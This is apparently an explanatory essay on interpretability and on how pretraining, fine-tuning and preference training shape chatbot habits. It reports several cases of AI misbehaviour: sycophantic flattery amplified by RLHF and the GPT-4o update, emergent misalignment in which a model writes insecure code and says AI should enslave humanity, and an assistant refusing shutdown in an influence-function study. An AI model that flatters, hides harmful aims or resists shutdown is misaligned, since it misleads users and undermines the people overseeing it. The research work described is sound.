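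The Pizza method uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, where 16 is the same as 4, the pairs 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 8 + 8 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 8 and 8 is at 8, directly opposite 2. All pairs with this sum have midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, so the network only has to identify which line a midpoint is on. The method fails for opposite numbers because pairs with different sums, such as 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, both have their midpoint at the centre. Using several circles helps, and the Pizza network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three.

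When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Clock formula, though wrong, still accounted for about 75% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 99% for the Pizza formula. A researcher who had never thought of the Pizza formula might have accepted the Clock formula and attributed the remaining 25% to noise.

Many of the networks used neither method in its circular form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for placing numbers on circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. The researchers left a detailed analysis of the others to future work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the apparently different methods share one abstract algorithm. If so, an explanation might carry over between networks at that abstract level but not in its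 details.

### When other parts compensate

A common way to test whether a part matters is to remove it and see how the output changes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that this test can badly understate what the part was doing. They gave 1,209 prompts to a language model with 7 billion weights. Each prompt called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's preferred token, and how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from a different prompt.

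For most prompts and layers, replacing a layer's output lowered the preferred token's score by less than the layer had contributed. The drop should have been at least as large as that contribution, since later layers may also depend on the output. When the researchers removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 began to contribute more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer there had added 10 points to the score of "baseball", removing it would lower the score by only about 3.

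A small drop in performance after a part is removed doesn't show that the part is unimportant, because other layers may take over its work. McGrath and colleagues suggest that removing the more important parts may even reduce performance the least. It is also unclear whether to credit the answer to the layer that normally produces it or to the layers that would take over.

Researchers can reduce the problem by recording how the later layers react, or by removing several parts together. The second option soon requires a lot of computation, because GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons. McGrath and colleagues studied only whole layers in one model, and they don't know why the compensation occurs. An earlier suggestion was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but their model was trained without it.

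### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even if removal tests worked perfectly, they might not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, and had learned XOR, which is 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

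There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check whether at least one input is on, check whether both are, and combine the results. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is. The two methods give the same answers but have different intermediate steps, so explaining the network requires identifying which method it uses and where each step takes place.

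Méloux and colleagues first tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. The circuits had about 536 valid interpretations each on average, and 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for places in the network that might carry them out. A match between an algorithm and part of the network passed if changing an intermediate step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to the network's activations. This is a demanding test, but 159 matches passed, including some for each algorithm.

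As the researchers increased the number of neurons per layer from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so it may allow unusually many explanations. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logical operations at once, although the decline levelled off after four operations. A language model learns far more, which might rule out many rival explanations, but Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

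Whether it matters which explanation is true depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who only wants to predict or change a reply can use any explanation that makes this possible. But someone who wants to know whether a chatbot refused a request because the request was dangerous or because it contained a certain word needs the true explanation.

### The cost of finding the best explanation

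Preferring simpler explanations didn't single one out in Méloux and colleagues' experiments either, and finding the smallest circuit that passes can take a great deal of computation. The XOR network has 18 connections, which gives 262,144 combinations of connections to keep or delete, and a computer can check these quickly. A network with 100 connections has about 10³⁰ combinations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

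Complexity theory studies whether a cleverer method could avoid such a search. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), by Pablo Barceló and colleagues, considers models that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no decision. A rejected loan applicant might ask for the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the decision. For a decision tree, which asks a series of questions, a computer can follow each path to the opposite decision and count the answers that would have to change. A computer can also find the number quickly for a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. For neural networks the problem is NP-hard, and computer scientists widely believe that no method can solve such a problem quickly in every case.

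The applicant might instead ask for the smallest set of inputs that guaranteed the decision, regardless of the other inputs. Finding that set is easy for linear models but hard even for decision trees, so a model can be readable for one purpose and not for another.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study questions about a network's internals, such as what is the smallest circuit that reproduces its behaviour. They prove that many of these questions are computationally hard for simple feed-forward networks, and that some remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough. They also identify more modest questions that a computer can answer quickly.

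These proofs concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every possible network, including networks designed to be difficult. Trained networks may be much easier to explain, and Nanda and colleagues did explain the one they studied. The proofs also do not rule out fast methods that usually find a good circuit, though a researcher who uses one may not know whether it has missed a smaller or quite different circuit.

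### Models that are readable from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should avoid these problems by using models they can read. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) summarises her objections to explaining a black box afterwards: the explanations are unstable, often misrepresent the model and don't guarantee accountability. One of Rudin's examples of a readable model is a set of three rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the secret tool in the *Loomis* case.

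Leonelli replies that a language model can't be replaced with a decision tree. Three rules can predict rearrest, but nobody can write a short list of rules that holds a conversation. This reply is good when the conversation itself is the product, but weaker when a chatbot helps to make a decision, because a developer can separate the conversation from the decision. Leonelli proposes such a system for deciding who is eligible for benefits. A language model would extract facts such as income and residency from what the applicant writes, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of explicitly stated probabilities, would do the reasoning. An applicant could then challenge a particular step. However, the language model could still misread the application, and Leonelli describes the translation between the two parts as unsolved.

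Some developers are trying to make the language model itself readable. Guide Labs claims that its model *Steerling-8B* (2026) can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The company also reports that the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that interpretability and capability improved together as the company used more computing power. These results count against the assumption that readable models must always perform worse. However, they are the company's own results and compare its model with others of similar size, so they don't show that a readable model can converse as well as the leading chatbots.

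It is less certain how much of Steerling-8B is readable. *Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, describes the model as passing its final activations through a layer of concepts just before it chooses tokens. Training appears to reward the model for matching some of these concepts to labels that people supplied. The post's author worries that the model could learn to display the right labels without using those concepts to make its decisions. Other concepts had no labels in advance, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes finding thousands of them after training, including one for British spelling and another for broken Unicode characters.

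Guide Labs says that users can suppress or amplify a concept while the model runs, which offers a way to test whether its label is accurate. If suppressing "baseball" leaves the probability of "ball" unchanged, the label was misleading. The Hydra effect should be less of a problem than in an ordinary network, because the concept layer comes just before the output and almost nothing after it could compensate for the suppressed concept. But if the post describes the design correctly, even a successful test would explain only the last step. The earlier layers determine which concepts become active, and they would be as hard to read as any other transformer's.

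## How training turns text and ratings into conversational habits

If a chatbot's calculations are too hard to read, its training might offer a shorter explanation of its replies. Developers choose the training data and specify exactly what the training optimises. Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns to produce replies that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. Each stage starts with the weights from the previous one, and each can leave habits that the developers didn't intend.

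### Pretraining

At every position in a training text, the network gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the T tokens of the text:

loss = −(1/T) × sum of log p(next token | earlier tokens)

In the baseball example, the network gave "ball" a probability of 0.67 and "pitcher" 0.09. The loss at that position is about 0.4 if the text continues with "ball" and about 2.4 if it continues with "pitcher". In the second case, training adjusts the weights to make "pitcher" more likely after similar text. The adjustment pushes the score of "pitcher" up in proportion to 1 − 0.09 and the other scores down in proportion to their probabilities. The formula doesn't measure truth or politeness, so a false sentence that people often repeat shapes the weights in the same way as a true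 one.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author, because predicting a story or an argument on a forum requires some model of what the people in it want and believe. A base model can already serve as a crude chatbot if the text is laid out as a conversation. The layout still matters after all three stages of training. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation markers, it continued them as part of a programmer's notebook file, writing several lines of metadata and no poem.

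Some odd conversational habits probably come from pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running some vending machines, promised to deliver a customer's goods in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such remarks to the many humans whose words and behaviour appear in the pretraining text.

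Base models also defer to claims in the prompt. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, including the base model of each. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and compared the probabilities of the answer letters. Much of the effect came from just mentioning a letter. Beyond that, a claim by the user or a professor raised a base model's log-odds for the suggested answer by about 1, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. A shift of this size makes a model choose B if it favoured the right answer over B by 2 to 1, but if it favoured the right answer by 20 to 1, the odds fall to about 7 to 1 and its answer stays the same.

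### Fine-tuning on example dialogues

For the next stage, developers collect prompts and good replies, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Training minimises the same loss as before, but developers usually calculate it only on the reply's tokens. An example that answers the baseball question with "The ball." makes those tokens more likely after that question. Because all prompts share the same weights, it also makes short, direct answers more likely after other questions. A few examples can therefore teach a general habit, and developers can't tell everything the model will learn from the examples by reading them.

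The habit of giving in when a user objects appears at this stage. Yao and colleagues let each model answer a question and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test this way mostly kept their correct answers, and almost never dropped the ones they had held most firmly. The released chatbots dropped more than half of their loosely held correct answers. They also dropped between 6% and 52% of the fifth they held most firmly, depending on the model.

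Models that had been fine-tuned but had not had preference training already showed the habit, so ratings can't be its only source. Example dialogues in which an assistant apologises after an objection might teach it, but Yao and colleagues didn't test which part of the data was responsible. They also studied mainly models with 7 to 8 billion weights that answered with a single letter, so models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

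### Preference training

In the third stage, raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. Developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score, r. The standard formula connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which pushes the preferred reply's score above the rejected reply's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

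Developers then adjust the chatbot to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ earlier model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting towards strange replies that happen to score well, and β sets the penalty's strength.

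Suppose a user states a mistaken belief. The earlier model gives an accurate reply 60% of the time and a flattering one 40% of the time, and raters prefer the flattering reply in 62% of comparisons. A preference of 62% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5, so the accurate reply can score 0 and the flattering one 0.5. With β = 0.25, the objective has these values:

| Share of flattering replies | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
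|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 83% | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The best share is about 83%. It comes from the general solution, in which each reply's new probability is proportional to

old probability × exp(r/β)

This gives 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.6 for the accurate reply and 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96 for the flattering one, so at the optimum the chatbot flatters 83% of the time, up from 40%. The raters' odds in favour of flattery were only about 1.6 to 1, but dividing the reward by 0.25 raises those odds to the fourth power, about 7 to 1, and the optimum multiplies the chatbot's old odds of flattering by about 7.

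The size of the effect depends heavily on β. With the same raters and the same earlier model, the share of flattering replies at the optimum would be 52% at β = 1, 64% at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 0.1. The effect also depends on how often the earlier model flattered the user. If it had done so only 1% of the time, the share at β = 0.25 would be about 7%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that training increases agreement with a user's false belief if agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of preference training, and the paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) They also derive the smallest correction that would prevent the increase. In the example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every flattering reply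 would return the share of such replies to 40%. Developers would need software that reliably recognises flattery, and training may lead the model to flattering replies that the software misses. The theory also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, whereas real training only approximates it.

### Do raters prefer flattery?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first detailed evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and had GPT-4 describe how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used these features to predict which reply the person had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred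 by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful replies. In the example above, if raters preferred the flattering reply 56% of the time, the share of flattering replies would still rise from 40% to about 64%.

Sharma and colleagues also had Claude 2's reward model score pairs of replies to people who held common misconceptions. A flattering reply scored higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. This overstates the model's bias toward flattery, because the researchers had chosen the most persuasive flattering reply from 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained the user's mistake, it usually scored higher, though for the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

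Shapira and colleagues tested newer, public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then drew several replies from a chatbot and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. As they drew more replies, the chatbot agreed with users more often on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a chatbot more or less sycophantic, depending on the question.

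This helps explain why researchers have disagreed about where sycophancy comes from. Yao and colleagues argue that those who found it in base models had measured deference to a claim in the prompt, while those who blamed later training had often measured whether models gave in to objections. A low rate of changed answers can also be misleading, because the later stages made models hold their answers more firmly, by a factor of roughly 2 to 20. A chatbot may therefore resist a wrong suggestion only because its original answer started with a larger lead. This firmness also makes the chatbot harder to correct when it is wrong.

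### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. Its replies flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. On the night of 27 April OpenAI changed the instructions its software places before each conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model.

OpenAI says its preference training combined several reward signals, including ones for accuracy, safety and whether users liked the reply. The update added another based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no numbers.

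A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a change can reverse a habit. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 below an accurate one, and the users' signal scores it 0.5 above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering reply ends up 0.14 behind, and its share falls from 40% to about 28% at β = 0.25. If the two signals have equal weight, the same scores put it 0.1 ahead, and its share rises from 40% to about 50%.

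The thumbs data may have been especially prone to this problem because users were rating replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that such ratings favour sycophancy more than those of independent raters, since people who hold a false belief may reward a reply that agrees with it. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

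OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tested for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway. OpenAI had already stated in writing that the model should not behave this way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has an entire section against sycophancy.

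### Data that taught something else

The people who pressed the thumbs-up button were rewarding replies they liked, but in two other experiments, the training data had no obvious connection to the habit it produced.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the first in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote such code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

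A control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user openly asked for it. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the misalignment depended on what the user had requested, not only on the flaws in the code.

Other researchers have obtained the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which reviews this work, mentions that it occurs in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. Even a rank-1 adapter can cause it. An adapter is a small add-on that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged, and a rank-1 adapter alters a whole matrix of weights using one column and one row of numbers. For a matrix of 1,600 by 6,400 weights, that is 8,000 trainable numbers instead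 of about 10 million. The misaligned models can still refuse directly harmful requests, so a test made up only of such requests could miss the problem.

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can acquire another model's trait from training data that doesn't mention it, an effect they call subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design, one model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on these numbers. The student sometimes acquires the trait and, when asked about its favourite animal, may reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

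One possible explanation is that the instruction changes activations in the teacher that affect both its remarks about animals and, very slightly, its choice of digits. A student with similar weights could then learn to imitate the digits by changing the same activations. If so, a developer could read all the data and find nothing to remove.

It is less clear how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and showed it in a small Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that uses adapters like the one described above. If so, the habit depends on how developers update the weights as well as on the data. The paper concentrates on models with published weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

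### Does training select a character?

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer an explanation for emergent misalignment and much else about chatbots. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They suggest predicting what an example will teach by asking what sort of person would give that reply to that prompt. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is probably careless or malicious, and a malicious person might also want to enslave humanity.

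In its strictest form, this idea treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, in which each example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose the network starts with three possible characters, and each would insert a security flaw, without being asked, with the probability in the second column. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Character | Chance of inserting a flaw | Before training | After one example | After two examples |
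|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1% | 90% | 25% | 1% |
| Careless | 20% | 9% | 50% | 31% |
| Malicious | 90% | 1% | 25% | 69% |

If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters might supply it equally often. The examples would then provide no evidence about character, and the probabilities would stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. This matches the result of the control experiment.

But the strict version seems to predict too much misalignment. Under it, thousands of examples should make the malicious character almost certain, yet Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers only about 20% of the time. The malicious character might often hide its intentions, but allowing for that makes the theory's predictions less definite. Marks and colleagues also think the strict version is probably too strong.

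Other evidence fits the general idea. Researchers trained a model on many descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of its answers. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. A model that had learned to use archaic names for birds began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Researchers have also found internal features that correspond to some character traits, and they can use these features to change a model's behaviour.

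Some behaviour doesn't look like any character's. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that this was a failed portrayal of a consistent character. They may be right, but if every reply that doesn't sound human can count as a failed portrayal, it is hard to say what evidence would refute the theory that the network portrays characters.

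The main rival accounts disagree about whether the Assistant's character is all there is to understand:

- On the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. Someone who fully understood the Assistant could predict the chatbot's behaviour.
- On the shoggoth view, which borrows the name of a monster from horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask. It might drop the mask in an unfamiliar situation.
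- On the router view, training creates a simple mechanism that switches between characters. A chatbot trained to hold users' attention might switch until one of its characters succeeds, even if none of them has that goal.
- On the actor view, another humanlike character plays the Assistant and may distort the part for its own purposes.
- On the narrative view, the network simulates a whole story, and a helpful Assistant could turn bad because the plot calls for it.

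Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide what to ask for. Heads leads to a simple probability question, and tails to a request for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the model strongly favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

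A neutral simulator should treat the coin as fair, so the later training had evidently changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The result doesn't support the shoggoth view either, since an aversion to poisoning people is what one would expect of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence settles the matter. They expect training to reuse characters from pretraining because this is easier than developing new goals, but acknowledge that much longer later training could weaken this tendency.

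Emergent misalignment may also occur because a general tendency to do harm is easier for training to reach than a tendency limited to one subject. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about research on the effect, reports that the general tendency achieves a lower training loss and is more stable. This is compatible with the explanation based on characters, since a malicious character might be what makes the general tendency easier to reach.

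### Why the recipe doesn't predict the habits

A designer who knows all the data, formulas and settings may still be wrong about whether training will strengthen or weaken a habit. Suppose accurate replies earn a reward of 0. Of the flattering replies, 95% are clumsy and earn −0.5, while 5% are charming and earn 1. Flattering replies earn −0.425 on average, so the designer might expect training to reduce flattery. At β = 1 it does, from 40% to 32% of replies. At β = 0.25 training raises flattery to 66%, because the exponential formula gives the few charming replies much more weight. To predict this, the designer would need to know the rewards of replies that the earlier model may hardly ever have produced.

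Findings about one model may not hold for another. Yao and colleagues followed two model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, through fine-tuning and then preference training. Preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give in to an objection that came with no argument, but it made OLMo 2 more likely to do so. The developers of both families have published their data and training stages, but Yao and colleagues still couldn't determine which factor caused the difference. Finding out would require retraining the models with one factor changed at a time, or a method that estimates the effect of particular examples without retraining.

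According to Intelligibberish, researchers asked AI safety experts before running the experiments whether fine-tuning on narrow harmful tasks would cause broader misalignment, and the experts failed to predict the result. The persona selection model now gives a reason to expect it, but Marks and colleagues already knew the result when they developed their account.

Measurements of a network may predict the effects of training better than intuition does. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. These activations predicted, to some extent, how well aligned the model's answers to different questions would be afterwards. If this works for other habits, developers could anticipate some of them, but they would have to measure the model's activations before training it.

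## Tracing a reply back to training data

Developers might be able to trace a particular reply to the texts behind it, even if they can't predict what training will teach a model. The most direct way would be to remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see whether the reply changes. Doing this for billions of documents would take too much computation, so researchers use less demanding methods. Text matching finds documents that share wording with the reply. Influence functions estimate how much the reply's probability would change if developers removed a document from the training data. The two methods can rank the same document very differently.

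### Finding shared wording

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that highlights passages in a reply that also appear word for word in the training data. The system works with OLMo 2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI whose openly available training data consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Tracing a reply of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

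The search is fast because the institute sorts the data in advance. The software treats every position in the training data as the start of a text and sorts these texts in dictionary order. To look up "the bat hits the ball", it goes to the middle of the list, works out which half the words belong in, and repeats the process with that half. Each step halves the list, so about 42 steps are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. If the exact words don't occur, the search ends between two entries, one of which must begin with the longest match, such as "the bat hits the". The software does this from every position in the reply and discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

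Many of the remaining matches are common phrases, so OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. For example, three rare tokens that each make up one in 100,000 tokens of the data have a product of 10⁻¹⁵, while ten common tokens that each make up one in 20 have a product of about 10⁻¹³. The shorter match therefore counts as more distinctive. For a reply of 458 tokens, the system keeps 23 matches and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It ranks these documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

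A user can open the documents to check a claim, such as OLMo's statement that Seattle's Space Needle dates from the 1962 World Fair. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the reply or as evidence that it is true. If a phrase occurs in a thousand documents, the system shows ten of them at random, and the model might have written the phrase without having seen those ten. A document that taught the model the same fact in different words won't appear.

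Even small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on fragments of more than 15, because each new name interrupted the match. Text matching would also reveal nothing when a model acquires a liking for cats from lists of numbers, an example of subliminal learning.

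The matches may also be in parts of the reply that the user doesn't care about. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) describes using OLMoTrace on OLMo 2's moral judgements. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself. Decisions are short, which may explain part of the difference, but users still learn little from the matches about why the model made its decision.

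### Estimating the effect of removal

Influence functions come from statistics and rely on gradients. A gradient measures how fast a quantity changes as a weight increases. Suppose a network with only one weight has finished training on 1,000 examples. A small increase in the weight would raise the reply's log-probability at a rate of 2 and one training example's log-probability at a rate of 3.

At the end of training, the examples that pull the weight up and those that pull it down are in balance. Removing this example takes away an upward pull of 3/1,000, or 0.003, so the weight falls until the pulls balance again. How far it falls depends on the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the pull changes as the weight moves. If the curvature is 10, the weight falls by 0.003/10 = 0.0003, and the reply's log-probability falls by 2 × 0.0003 = 0.0006. In general, for N training examples,

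change in log-probability ≈ −(1/N) × reply's gradient × (1/curvature) × example's gradient

Removing the example would lower the reply's probability from 0.67 to about 0.6696. If the example's gradient were −3 instead, removing it would make the reply slightly more likely.

In a real network, each gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and the curvature is a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. With a billion weights, the matrix would have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

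The formula also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom, but neither is true of large neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence as how the trained model would respond if an example were given slightly more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of the result of retraining without it.

### What the first large studies found

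*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models in earlier work had 300 million. The paper used an approximation of the curvature called EK-FAC and considered only the weights in the feed-forward layers.

Grosse and colleagues traced one reply in which an assistant refused to be shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, and one was about an Israeli governing coalition. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. They concluded that this role-playing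 comes from imitating examples in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning, which fits Marks and colleagues' later theory that chatbots play characters learned in pretraining. However, the assistant was a fine-tuned model, and the researchers calculated influence only for pretrained ones, so their results don't show what fine-tuning contributed to the reply.

They also found that a training passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. A text that mentions the bat before the ball might influence the answer to the baseball question, but one that mentions the ball first would have almost no influence.

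Influence on a reply was usually spread across many passages. In the one-weight example, removing one training example lowers the reply's probability by 0.06%, but removing 100 similar ones would lower it by about 6%. A list of the ten most influential documents can therefore leave out most of the influence.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models' answers to factual and mathematical questions. The models had 7 and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

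Documents that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence answers to other slope questions. Some of the highest-ranked documents showed, in formulas or code, how to calculate a slope. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models had learned procedures from such documents rather than retrieving stored answers. If so, someone who asks which text produced a mathematical answer may get a list of worked examples with different numbers.

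### Testing the estimates against retraining

These findings depend on the accuracy of the estimates behind them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged and errors in approximating the curvature of the loss. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

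*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways to test attribution methods. Researchers can retrain models on part of the data and compare the results with a method's predictions, or check whether the method ranks known supporting documents near the top.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested tracing methods by repeatedly fine-tuning Google's Gemma-2B, leaving out a different random 1% of the examples each time. They measured how well each method predicted the order of the resulting losses, with 1 being a perfect score and 0 no better than chance. Their own method scored 0.97, while existing methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than chance. MAGIC works backwards through every step of training to calculate how each example affected the result, rather than relying on the finished network alone. This takes three to five times as much computation as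 the training itself for every reply examined. The predictions also became less accurate when the researchers removed more of the data.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to trace many replies by examining combinations of them in a single backward pass. The language model they tested had only 92 million weights.

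Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting weights and the order of the examples the same in every run. This makes accurate prediction possible, because training otherwise involves chance. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out that training on the same data can produce different models, so leaving out a given document can have a range of effects. According to *f-INE* (2025), several common methods give an example a different influence score when only the order of the training data changes.

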